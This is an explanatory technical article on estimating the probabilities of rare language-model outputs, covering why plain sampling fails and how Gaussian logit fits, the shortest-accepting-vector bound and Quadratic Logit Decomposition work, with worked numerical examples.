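# Estimating rare language model outputs from fitted activation distributions and propagated moments

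## What is the tail probability of a language model's output, and why does plain sampling miss it?

Low probability estimation means estimating the chance that a model's output has a given property when that chance is too small to measure by plain sampling. Plain sampling runs the model on random inputs and counts how often the property appears. The chance being estimated is called a tail probability because statisticians call the rare end of a distribution its tail. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and built the benchmark that supplies most of the evidence on trained models.

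Such numbers matter partly because of scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. They also matter because the inputs can change. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gave this as the main reason, since an input that is extremely rare in testing may become common in use, perhaps because somebody deliberately searches for it.

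### From tokens to a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The benchmark's models are transformers of one to four layers with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each layer turns its input into vectors of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last activation before the output, called the pre-unembedding activation, has 512 numbers in these models. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has 512 rows and one column per token, gives each token a score called its logit.

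Just before that multiplication, the model applies LayerNorm, which recentres and rescales the vector. Wu and Hilton work with the vector after this step. Parulekar and Liu re-ran the benchmark with a new method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They fit their distribution to the vector before LayerNorm, so that their search can move activations without being constrained by the rescaling.

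Chat software usually picks the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 there is no randomness: the token with the highest logit wins. The model M then becomes an ordinary function that maps an input x to a single token M(x), and all the chance lies in the input. With D for the distribution of inputs and t for the target token, the quantity to estimate is

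Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

D has to be formally specified, meaning that the rule for producing inputs is exact enough for a computer to follow. One of the benchmark's eight distributions consists of random hexadecimal characters, for instance, and all eight choose the token at each position independently of the others. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a plain-language account of the benchmark, notes that D could also be the output of another generative model, and that the property could be something more complex, like "GPT-4, asked whether this code contains bugs, ends its answer with yes". The benchmark deliberately uses a simpler property, a single output token at temperature 0. Hilton's example of a target was "tree", which is harmless, and a filter could block any single token anyway. This setting is useful because researchers can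 find the true probabilities by brute force and compare the estimates with them.

The tail probability depends on the input distribution D as well as on the model. A token that is almost never the model's most likely next token after random hexadecimal characters may very often be the most likely after English prose. The tail probability also differs from the probability of an output when the prompt is fixed and only the model's sampling is random. Liu and colleagues estimate this fixed-prompt probability, as do Angell, Singhal and colleagues in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

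The same event can be described in terms of activations. Token t has a higher logit than another token j when the activation has a larger dot product with t's column of the unembedding matrix than with j's. This gives one linear inequality for each of the 48,261 other tokens, and the activations that satisfy all of them form the acceptance region of t. The tail probability is the probability that a random input's activation lands in this region. If we knew the distribution of the activations, we could compute this probability without having to sample an input that produces t.

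### Why plain sampling returns zero

Plain sampling draws n inputs, counts the k that produce the target token, and reports k/n. If the true probability is p, the report is right on average, and its standard error (its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is about

1/√(np).

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits, np, rather than on the number of runs, n. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred hits.

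Wu and Hilton gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model runs and chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling on that budget would perform as follows:

| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Chance of at least one hit | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 66 | nearly 100% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.65% | 10⁹ |
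| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.0066% | 10¹¹ |

In the row for 10⁻⁷, plain sampling returns zero more than 99 times in 100. Otherwise it returns at least 1/65,536, which is about 150 times the true probability. The estimates average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to it.

If p were above about 3/n, here 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, there would be less than a 5% chance of getting no hits in 65,536 samples. But we can't use a count of zero to distinguish between probabilities far below that level. A token with probability 10⁻¹⁰ gives no hits 99.9993% of the time, and a token with probability 10⁻²⁰ gives none practically always. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the first would appear about every four days and the second about once in 110 million years. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu's 2025 undergraduate thesis, gives the general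 rule that n random inputs reveal almost nothing about behaviours much rarer than 1/n.

Sampling needs ten times as many runs to measure a probability one tenth as large with the same relative accuracy. Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² inputs per distribution, about 4.3 billion, to obtain the benchmark's reference values. Parulekar and Liu point out that even with this many runs, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to be output only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Billions of runs are also practical only because these models are tiny.

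### Mean, variance and the Gaussian tail

The alternatives to counting require a few ideas from statistics, and a made-up example illustrates most of them. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 512, and four equally likely inputs gave the activations (5, 2), (5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −2).

The mean of the first coordinate is (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Every value is 2 away from the mean, so the variance is 4, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 2. The second coordinate has mean 0 and variance (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

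A Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the bell curve, and its mean μ and standard deviation σ determine it completely. Its height at a value y is proportional to exp(−(y−μ)²/2σ²). Because the distance from the mean is squared inside an exponential, the tail thins out very fast. The chance of exceeding the mean by more than two standard deviations is 2.3%, by more than five about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and by more than six about 10⁻⁹. The benchmark's probabilities, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, correspond to thresholds between 4.3 and 6 standard deviations above the mean. In 65,536 Gaussian draws, about one exceeds the mean by more than 4.2 standard deviations. A sample of that size therefore has almost no data in the benchmark's range, and anyone who fits a Gaussian to it has to assume that the Gaussian shape continues there.

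### Correlation, independence and whitening

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their differences from their means. In the example, the four products are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the covariance is 2. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 2/(2 × 1.41) = 0.71. For a vector with many coordinates, a covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else.

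Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives every coordinate mean zero and variance one and removes the correlations between them. We find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and replace each activation a by u = A⁻¹(a − μ), where μ is now the vector of means. In the example, A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so u₁ = (a₁ − 3)/2 and u₂ = a₂ − u₁. The four activations become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Whitening matters in practice because a few coordinates of raw transformer activations can vary on a scale orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and without rescaling they dominate every measure of distance.

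Uncorrelated is a weaker condition than independent, and the difference matters in much of this subject. Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, so the probability that both fall in given ranges is the product of the separate probabilities. Uncorrelated quantities happen to be independent in the whitened example, and they always are when they are jointly Gaussian. In other cases they may not be, and Parulekar and Liu raise this objection to methods that whiten activations and then treat the pieces as independent.

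Assuming that white data have independent coordinates can make a tail estimate much too low or too high. Suppose two coordinates are both zero on 99% of inputs, and on the other 1% each is +10 or −10, decided by separate fair coin tosses. Both have mean zero and variance one, and their covariance is zero, so the data are white. Each coordinate equals +10 with probability 0.005, so independence would give a probability of 0.005², or 0.000025, that both do. The true probability is 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025, a hundred times higher, because the two coordinates are nonzero on the same inputs. Independence can also overestimate the probability. Suppose the pair takes the values (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41) equally often. These data are also white to within rounding, and independence gives a 1 in 16 chance that both coordinates exceed 1, but they never do.

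### Importance sampling

There is an older remedy for rare events, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the activations. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the event is common, and corrects each hit for the distortion. Write D(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities that the two distributions give to an input x, and let 1(x) be 1 if M(x) = t and 0 otherwise. Then

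Pr(M(x) = t) = Σ D(x) · 1(x) = Σ Q(x) · (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1(x).

The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from Q, where each input that triggers the token has weight D(x)/Q(x). The identity is exact as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every such input that D can produce.

Suppose a model outputs the target token exactly when the last five characters of a random hexadecimal string are all "a". The true probability is (1/16)⁵, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so 65,536 plain samples have about a 6% chance of including at least one such string. Now suppose Q gives "a" a probability of 1/2 at each of those five positions. The event then occurs in 1 of 32 draws on average, and each hit has weight (1/16)⁵/(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,768. Multiplying the hit rate by this weight gives the true probability. With 65,536 draws from Q, we expect about 2,000 hits and a relative error near 2%.

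The example is easy because its author knew the trigger. Without that knowledge, someone has to search for a Q that reaches the rare inputs, and if the search misses them, the estimate is zero again. Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods still outperformed the methods that fit distributions on the benchmark.

### Two routes that do not need a hit

Wu and Hilton call the first alternative activation extrapolation. It runs the model on ordinary inputs from D, records the activations or logits, fits a distribution to them, and computes how much of that distribution falls in the acceptance region. The method still samples tens of thousands of inputs on the benchmark, but it doesn't need to sample the rare event, because the estimate can be positive even if none of the recorded activations fall in the acceptance region.

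The second route, moment propagation, uses the network's weights to calculate how each layer changes the mean and covariance of the inputs, ending with a description of the output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a version that treats every layer's activations as Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea furthest. Its method runs no samples through the network and adds higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simple stacks of matrix multiplications and elementwise functions, with random weights and Gaussian inputs, so its results do not carry over directly to a trained language model.

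Both methods can estimate probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that flags an output only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature inside the model drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, then treating the features as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends on the independence assumption. If the 20 features were always active together, the true probability would be one in a hundred.

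Plain sampling has only random error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. A fitted distribution can also have error because its assumed shape is wrong. With more samples, the mean and covariance of a fitted Gaussian become more accurate, but if the true tail is not Gaussian, the estimated tail probability converges to the wrong value.

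## What does a Gaussian fitted to the logits say about a rare token?

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest form of activation extrapolation, and Wu and Hilton included it in their benchmark as a baseline. For each run of the model, it measures the gap between the highest logit and the target token's logit. It assumes that this gap follows a Gaussian distribution.

### One number per run

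GLD starts by running the model on inputs drawn from D. For each input x it records the gap

Δ(x) = (logit of the target t) − (highest logit of any other token).

The model outputs t when the gap is above zero, and for a rare token the gap is nearly always well below it. The estimate is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the recorded gaps exceeds zero. This probability is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one, falls below z. If μ is −12 and σ is 2.4, zero lies 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

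Wu and Hilton's own definition takes the highest logit over all tokens, including the target, so their gap is never positive and equals zero when the target has the highest logit. The two definitions agree on every input that doesn't produce the target, so they give the same μ and σ for a token so rare that no input in the sample produces it.

The method takes very little compute because every run produces a logit for every token, so one set of runs can be used for all 48,262 possible targets. It also needs only samples from D, whereas importance sampling needs the probability of each input. Alignment Research Center notes that GLD would work unchanged on inputs whose tokens depend on one another, although the tokens in the benchmark's inputs are independent.

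### How much depends on the shape

With 65,536 recorded gaps, random error in μ and σ has little effect on the estimate. If the gaps are Gaussian, the standard error of σ is about 0.3% of σ, and an error that size changes the estimate in the example by about 7%. Larger errors come from assuming the wrong spread or the wrong shape in the tail.

The table compares the example with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 10% larger and with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Lowering the Student-t's "degrees of freedom" makes its tails heavier. The table uses 5, the value Parulekar and Liu chose for activations after a Gaussian did worse in their tuning runs. This Student-t has the same mean and variance as the original Gaussian.

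| Distribution of the gap | Share between −16.8 and −7.2 | Chance of reaching zero | Expected hits in 65,536 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 2.4 | 95.4% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.64 | 93.1% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom, σ = 2.4 | 95.1% | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 44 |

The wider Gaussian gives the token nearly ten times the probability that the original Gaussian does. The Student-t gives it over 2,000 times the original's probability, even though the two differ by less than half a percentage point in the share of inputs they place within two standard deviations of the mean. Far from the mean, the Student-t's tail probability falls roughly as the inverse fifth power of the distance, so doubling the distance divides the probability by about 32, while a Gaussian tail falls much faster.

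A sample of 65,536 runs would expose this particular Student-t, because it would contain about 44 hits on average. A departure from the Gaussian is harder to detect when it is too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the gaps follow the original Gaussian except that one input in 100,000 contains a pattern that raises the target's logit by 12. Half of the inputs with the pattern then produce the target, so its true probability is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times the GLD estimate. But about half of all samples of 65,536 inputs would contain no input with the pattern. The gaps in those samples would follow the original Gaussian, so no statistical test on them could reveal the error.

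### Constants fitted to the true probabilities

On the benchmark, Wu and Hilton did not report Φ(μ/σ) directly. They used

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

where a, b, c and ε are adjustable constants. This expression copies the height of the Gaussian curve, which is a good stand-in for the tail probability far from the mean. With a = 0.707, b = −2.6 and the other two constants at zero, it stays within 17% of the exact Gaussian tail for all probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

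Other values of a, ε and c change the assumed tail. Lowering a from 0.707 to 0.643 has the same effect as making every standard deviation 10% larger. A positive ε raises the estimates for tokens whose gaps vary little, and a positive c sets a minimum for all the estimates.

Wu and Hilton fitted these constants to known true probabilities, so GLD's benchmark results depend partly on those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object to this kind of calibration for all the benchmark's methods, because someone estimating a rare event in deployment wouldn't have the true probabilities. The fit can correct a tail that is too thin on average, but it can do little about errors that differ from token to token, because once ε is fixed, the formula ranks tokens by |μ|/(σ + ε) whatever the other constants are. The Alignment Research Center reports that even with this calibration, GLD did barely better than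 giving every token the same well-chosen probability.

### A Gaussian for the whole activation

GLD can fail even when the logits are exactly Gaussian, because the highest of several Gaussian quantities is generally not Gaussian. Suppose the target token's logit is always 0 and the only two other tokens have logits 5 + 3g and 5 − 3g, where g is a standard Gaussian. The higher of these two logits is always at least 5, so the target never has the highest logit. The target's logit minus the highest logit is −5 − 3|g|, which has mean −7.4 and standard deviation 1.8. GLD fits a Gaussian to this difference and estimates the target's probability as about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

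Fitting a Gaussian to the whole pre-unembedding activation avoids this mistake because it keeps the rivals separate. The fit uses the sample mean and covariance. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* cites the standard result behind this choice, which is that the Gaussian with the matching mean and covariance has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of any Gaussian. This divergence is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the fitted density. Ordinary activations dominate this average, so the Gaussian that minimizes it can still have a badly wrong tail.

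Whitening turns the fitted Gaussian into a standard one, whose 512 coordinates are independent. Write m for the mean activation, so that a whitened vector u corresponds to the activation Au + m, and write w_j for token j's column of the unembedding matrix. The target beats or ties with rival j when

p_j · u + g_j ≥ 0, where p_j = Aᵀ(w_t − w_j) and g_j = m · (w_t − w_j).

The number g_j is the average difference between the two logits, and the length of p_j is the standard deviation of that difference. The inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The acceptance region is the intersection of the half-spaces for all the rivals, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Including ties does not change the Gaussian probability.

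When the target's logit is below rival j's on average, the distance from the origin to boundary j is −g_j/‖p_j‖. This is the GLD calculation for a single rival. The Gaussian assumption is consistent in this case because the difference between two jointly Gaussian logits is also Gaussian.

The shortest vector in the acceptance region is u*, and its length is β. A standard Gaussian has density proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), so u* is also the point in the region with the highest density. In this sense, it is the most likely activation that produces the target.

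The shortest accepting vector, u*, is not typical, however. A random draw from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian has a length of about √512, or 22.6, because each of the 512 coordinates contributes a little. If β is 5, u* is much shorter than that. An accepting draw is unusual because it reaches at least 5 along one particular direction, and its other coordinates can also be large. It may also be that no input produces u*, since text can produce only some points in activation space.

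### A bound from the nearest point

The fitted Gaussian gives the acceptance region a probability of at most Φ(−β) if the region doesn't contain the origin. For a rare token it normally doesn't, because the average activation produces some other token.

To prove the bound, take any vector u in the region. By convexity, the region also contains u* + s(u − u*) for every s between 0 and 1. No vector in the region is shorter than u*, so

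‖u*‖² + 2s u* · (u − u*) + s²‖u − u*‖² ≥ ‖u*‖².

Subtracting ‖u*‖² from both sides and dividing by s gives 2u* · (u − u*) + s‖u − u*‖² ≥ 0. As s shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, leaving u* · u ≥ ‖u*‖² = β². Dividing by β shows that every accepting vector has a component of at least β in the direction of u*, so the whole region lies on or beyond the plane through u* perpendicular to u*. Under a standard Gaussian, the component in any fixed direction is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, which is at least β with probability Φ(−β).

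The bound is exact when only one rival matters, but can be loose when several do. Suppose the target wins when the first whitened coordinate is at least 3 and the second is at least 4. The nearest point to the origin is (3, 4), so β is 5 and the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The exact Gaussian probability is Φ(−3) × Φ(−4), or 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventh of the bound. If twenty coordinates must each be at least 1, β is √20 = 4.47 and the bound is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, but the exact probability is about 10⁻¹⁶.

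One way to estimate the probability under the fitted Gaussian without running the model again is importance sampling in activation space. This method draws vectors from a Gaussian centred on u*, keeps those in the acceptance region, and weights each by exp(β²/2 − u · u*). Each draw requires only a multiplication by the unembedding matrix.

Both the bound and this more precise figure apply to the fitted Gaussian, and the true probability can be higher than either. The geometric half of the proof holds for any distribution, because every accepting activation lies beyond the plane, but the step to Φ(−β) requires a Gaussian distribution. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes only a mean of zero and a variance of one, limits the chance of reaching 5 standard deviations to 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8%. Assuming a Gaussian lowers that limit by a factor of more than 130,000.

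### Finding the shortest accepting vector

Finding u* means minimising a length subject to 48,261 linear inequalities. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima to trap a solver. Wu and Hilton use a randomized projection routine. The basic operation in projection methods takes a vector x that violates an inequality, p · x + g < 0, and moves it to the nearest point that satisfies it:

x − ((p · x + g)/‖p‖²) p.

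Satisfying one inequality can break another, so a projection method has to keep checking and correcting.

The order of the corrections can affect the result. Suppose a vector in the plane must satisfy two conditions, that its second coordinate is at least 1 and that its coordinates sum to at least 3. Projecting the origin onto the first condition gives (0, 1), and projecting that point onto the second gives (1, 2), which satisfies both and has length 2.24. Starting with the second condition gives (1.5, 1.5), which already satisfies the first and has length 2.12. Simple repeated projection can therefore end at an accepting vector that isn't the shortest. Dykstra's algorithm, a standard refinement, avoids this by undoing its previous correction for a condition before projecting onto that condition again.

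A vector that is slightly too long can invalidate the bound. If the true β is 5 and a solver returns 5.1, the computed upper bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the fitted Gaussian's actual probability may lie between the two.

Parulekar and Liu found a related error in Wu and Hilton's public code. To ignore tiny violations, the routine was supposed to accept any inequality with p · x + g above a small negative tolerance, but it flagged every inequality whose value was below a small positive tolerance. The shortest accepting vector lies on at least one boundary, where the value is zero, so the faulty test counted the correct answer as a violation. Wu and Hilton use this vector to choose a direction for Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), and correcting the error improved QLD's results.

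### The same construction in structural engineering

Engineers developed very similar calculations to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes Cornell's 1969 index, which is the mean of a structure's safety margin divided by the margin's standard deviation. GLD uses the same ratio, where the margin is how far the target's logit falls below the largest logit.

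This ratio depends on how one writes the margin. A token wins when Δ is above 0, or equivalently when e^Δ is above 1, but Gaussians fitted to Δ and to e^Δ give different probabilities. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed an index without this problem. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) defines it as the shortest distance from the origin to the failure surface, in standard deviations, after the uncertain quantities are transformed into independent standard Gaussians. This index is the same as β, except that the event is failure instead of the target token winning.

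The first-order reliability method replaces the failure surface with a flat one through the nearest point and gives the failure probability as Φ(−β). *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) presents this as an approximation, since a real failure surface may curve towards the origin or away from it. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) includes a test in which the method gave a failure probability of 3.07 × 10⁻³, against 2.87 × 10⁻³ from ten million random samples. It also warns that the method is less accurate when the surface curves sharply near the nearest point or when there are several such points. A token's acceptance region has only one nearest point because it is convex, and replacing its boundary with a plane can only raise the Gaussian probability.

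The engineering method starts from specified distributions for quantities such as loads and material strengths, and transforms them into standard Gaussians in a way that preserves their probabilities, including those in the tails. Whitening matches only the mean and covariance of the activations, so Φ(−β) can be far from the true probability of landing beyond the plane through u*, even when that plane is in exactly the right place.

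## How does recombining sampled activations reach smaller probabilities?

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) also starts from the activations of ordinary inputs, but it doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. It splits each whitened activation into two parts, swaps the parts between samples, and counts how many of the combinations produce the target token. With n samples there are n² combinations, so the benchmark's 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, which matches the number of model runs used to compute the benchmark's reference values. However, QLD has to assume that the two parts are independent.

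In his thesis, Wu describes the fitted distribution as a sum of two independent discrete random variables. Each variable takes only values that occurred in the sample, so if the sampled values have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the fitted distribution keeps those tails.

### The algorithm

Wu and Hilton's procedure for a target token t has six steps:

1. Draw n inputs from D, run the model on each, and record the pre-unembedding activation v_i.
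2. Compute the sample mean m and covariance Σ. Add a tiny constant to each diagonal entry of Σ.
3. Use this mean and covariance to whiten each activation, and call the result u_i.
4. Choose a unit vector d in the whitened space. Wu and Hilton use the direction of u*, the shortest accepting vector.
5. Split each whitened activation into the number a_i = d · u_i, which measures how far it reaches along d, and the remainder b_i = u_i − a_i d, which is perpendicular to d.
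6. Count the pairs (i, j) for which a_i d + b_j lies in the acceptance region, and divide by n².

Step 2 needs the constant because LayerNorm recentres every activation, which leaves one combination of the 512 coordinates with no variance. Without the constant, the whitening matrix A would have no inverse.

The count in step 6 includes the pairs with i = j, which are the original samples. A sampled input that produces the target therefore counts as one accepted pair among the n².

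Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the target, so Wu and Hilton ran them once for each model and input distribution and reused the activations for all the targets they tested, usually 256. Their importance sampling methods need separate model runs for each target.

### Counting the pairs without listing them

Checking 4.3 billion pairs one at a time would mean multiplying 4.3 billion vectors by the unembedding matrix. QLD avoids this because the acceptance region is convex. If we fix b_j and vary a, the vector a d + b_j moves along a straight line. The part of a line inside a convex region has no gaps, so the accepted values of a form a single interval, which may be empty.

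The ends of the interval come from the half-spaces of the last section. Substituting a d + b_j into the condition for beating rival k gives

(p_k · d) a + p_k · b_j + g_k ≥ 0.

This is an inequality in the single unknown a. If p_k · d is positive, a must be at least −(p_k · b_j + g_k)/(p_k · d). If p_k · d is negative, the same expression is an upper limit. If p_k · d is zero, whether b_j passes against this rival does not depend on a. The interval for b_j runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit across all 48,261 rivals.

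We then sort the n values of a once. For each b_j, we use two binary searches to count the sorted values inside its interval. A binary search through 65,536 values takes about 16 comparisons. Adding up the n counts gives exactly the same total as checking every pair.

Most of the remaining work is multiplying the 65,536 remainders by the unembedding matrix, which takes about 3.2 × 10¹² arithmetic operations. Parulekar and Liu measured a median of 3.3 × 10¹² operations and 1.3 seconds per target on the two-layer model, excluding the shared model runs. The two importance sampling methods took 72 and 132 seconds.

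### Five samples by hand

Suppose the whitened space has only two dimensions, d points along the first axis, and the five sampled activations (a, b) are

(−2, −2), (−1, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1).

Both coordinates have mean zero and variance 2, and their covariance is zero. Full whitening would divide each coordinate by about 1.41. Skipping that division keeps the numbers whole and doesn't change which pairs are accepted.

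The target has three rivals and beats them when

- a + b ≥ 1.5 (rival 1),
- 3a − b ≥ 4.5 (rival 2),
- a − b ≤ 4 (rival 3).

The shortest vector that satisfies all three conditions is (1.5, 0), so Wu and Hilton's rule would choose the first axis. The sum a + b is −4 for the first sample and 1 for the other four, so none of the five produces the target and plain counting gives an estimate of zero.

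QLD takes each b in turn and works out which values of a would be accepted with it:

| b | Rival 1 needs a of at least | Rival 2 needs a of at least | Rival 3 needs a of at most | Accepted interval | Sampled a inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 2 | empty | none |
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.17 | 3 | 2.5 to 3 | none |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 to 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 5 | 1.83 to 5 | 2 |
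| 2 | −0.5 | 2.17 | 6 | 2.17 to 6 | none |

Two of the 25 pairs, (2, 0) and (2, 1), are accepted, so the estimate is 8%. The sample with a = 2 was far enough along d but had the wrong remainder, while the samples with b = 0 and b = 1 had suitable remainders but weren't far enough along d.

Whether 8% is a better answer than zero depends on how a and b are related. If they are independent and take these five values equally often, 8% is exactly right. But if these five inputs are the only ones the model receives, a + b never exceeds 1 and the true probability is zero. The five samples and their covariance are the same in both cases.

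### Independence and bias

The first of Wu and Hilton's two conditions for QLD to work well is that a and b should be approximately independent. We can write down what happens when they aren't. Let p be the true probability of the target and q the probability that a from one random input and b from another, unrelated one combine into an accepted activation. Of the n² pairs, n are original samples, and each of these is accepted with probability p. The others are accepted with probability q. With the whitening and d held fixed, the average estimate is therefore

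p/n + (1 − 1/n) q.

If a and b are independent, q equals p and the estimate is right on average. Otherwise the estimate approaches q as n grows, and with 65,536 samples the p term has almost no weight. This would explain why QLD's performance levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods when Wu and Hilton used far more samples.

Whitening makes a uncorrelated with every coordinate of b, which Wu and Hilton call only a first step towards independence. Exact independence is impossible here because LayerNorm rescales every activation to a fixed size, so an unusually large a limits how large b can be. Recombining can pair a large a from one input with a large b from another, giving an activation a size that no real input could produce. This effect may be small because the difference is spread over 512 coordinates, but a and b can also depend on each other in ways that are harder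 to see.

### Why both parts should matter

The second condition, which affects the variance of the estimate, is that a and b should contribute about equally to producing the target. Recombination can help only if the target requires unusual values of both a and b, because those values can then come from different samples.

Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three cases in which a and b are single numbers drawn from independent standard Gaussians, so there is no bias:

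- The model outputs the target when a > 10. The remainder is irrelevant, so swapping it changes nothing. The share of accepted pairs is exactly the share of accepted samples, and QLD needs about 1/p samples, as plain sampling does.
- The model outputs the target when a + b > 10√2. The two parts have equal weight, and about p^(−1/2) samples are enough.
- The model outputs the target when a + 2b > 10√5. The weights are unequal, and QLD needs about p^(−5/9) samples.

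The thresholds differ so that p is the same each time. Dividing each condition by the length of its weight vector gives the event that one standard Gaussian exceeds 10, which has probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. "Enough" here means that QLD will consistently return a positive estimate, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy.

All three cases follow from one formula. Write the condition as

αa + √(1 − α²) b > T,

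with α between 0 and 1. The largest of n standard Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln n). QLD tries every combination, so it will pair the largest a with the largest b, and the left side then reaches

(α + √(1 − α²)) √(2 ln n).

Plain sampling only sees each a with its own b, and its largest value is about √(2 ln n). The probability p is roughly exp(−T²/2), so T is about √(2 ln(1/p)). Setting QLD's largest value equal to T and solving for n gives

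n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

When α is 1, the exponent is −1. With equal weights, α is 1/√2, so the sum in the brackets is √2 and the exponent is −1/2. With weights in the ratio 1 to 2, the sum is 3/√5 and its square is 9/5, so the exponent is −5/9.

| Weights of the two parts | Samples needed at p = 10⁻⁵ | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 | 700,000 | 33 million |
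| 1 to 2 | 600 | 7,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 to 1 | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

Most of the gain remains when the split is moderately uneven, but at a ratio of 1 to 10, estimating the rarer targets would take much more than the benchmark's budget.

Wu and Hilton chose that budget partly because 65,536² is greater than 10⁹, which should give QLD some signal over the whole range of targets. At the bottom of the range, the budget is marginal even with equal weights. The formula leaves out slowly growing factors, and a more careful calculation puts the requirement at 10⁻⁹ nearer 90,000 samples than 32,000. With 65,536 samples, QLD should find 4.3 accepted pairs on average, but in this idealised case only a little over half of all runs would find any. The accepted pairs come in clusters because pairs share samples, and a single very large a can produce many accepted pairs at once. If the pairs were independent,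 about 99% of runs would find at least one.

Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets to measure how much its estimates vary. In every combination of model and input distribution, the typical spread between runs was at most 0.04 in the base-10 logarithm, or about 10%. This is much smaller than QLD's errors, which differ between tokens by factors of 4 to 60. The spread may leave out some of the sampling noise, though, because their code caches activations so that different targets can share them. If the five runs also shared one cached set, the spread reflects only the randomness in the search for d.

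### Choosing the direction

The part along d has one dimension and the remainder has 511, so for most choices of d the outcome depends almost entirely on the remainder. If only one rival matters and d is chosen at random, d typically has a weight of about 1/√512, or 0.044, in the condition for beating that rival. Putting α = 0.044 into the formula gives an exponent of −0.92, so a target with probability 10⁻⁹ would need about 190 million samples. To balance the remainder, d has to carry about half of the total influence. Wu and Hilton say informally that d should be about 256 times as important as the average direction, since 256 is half the number of dimensions.

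They tried several directions before settling on that of the shortest accepting vector, u*. One was the target token's column of the unembedding matrix, converted to whitened coordinates. The target's logit rises fastest in this direction, but this choice ignores the other tokens, whose logits may rise just as fast. Another was the average of all accepted vectors under a standard Gaussian, which takes the whole acceptance region into account, whereas u* is only the region's closest point to the origin.

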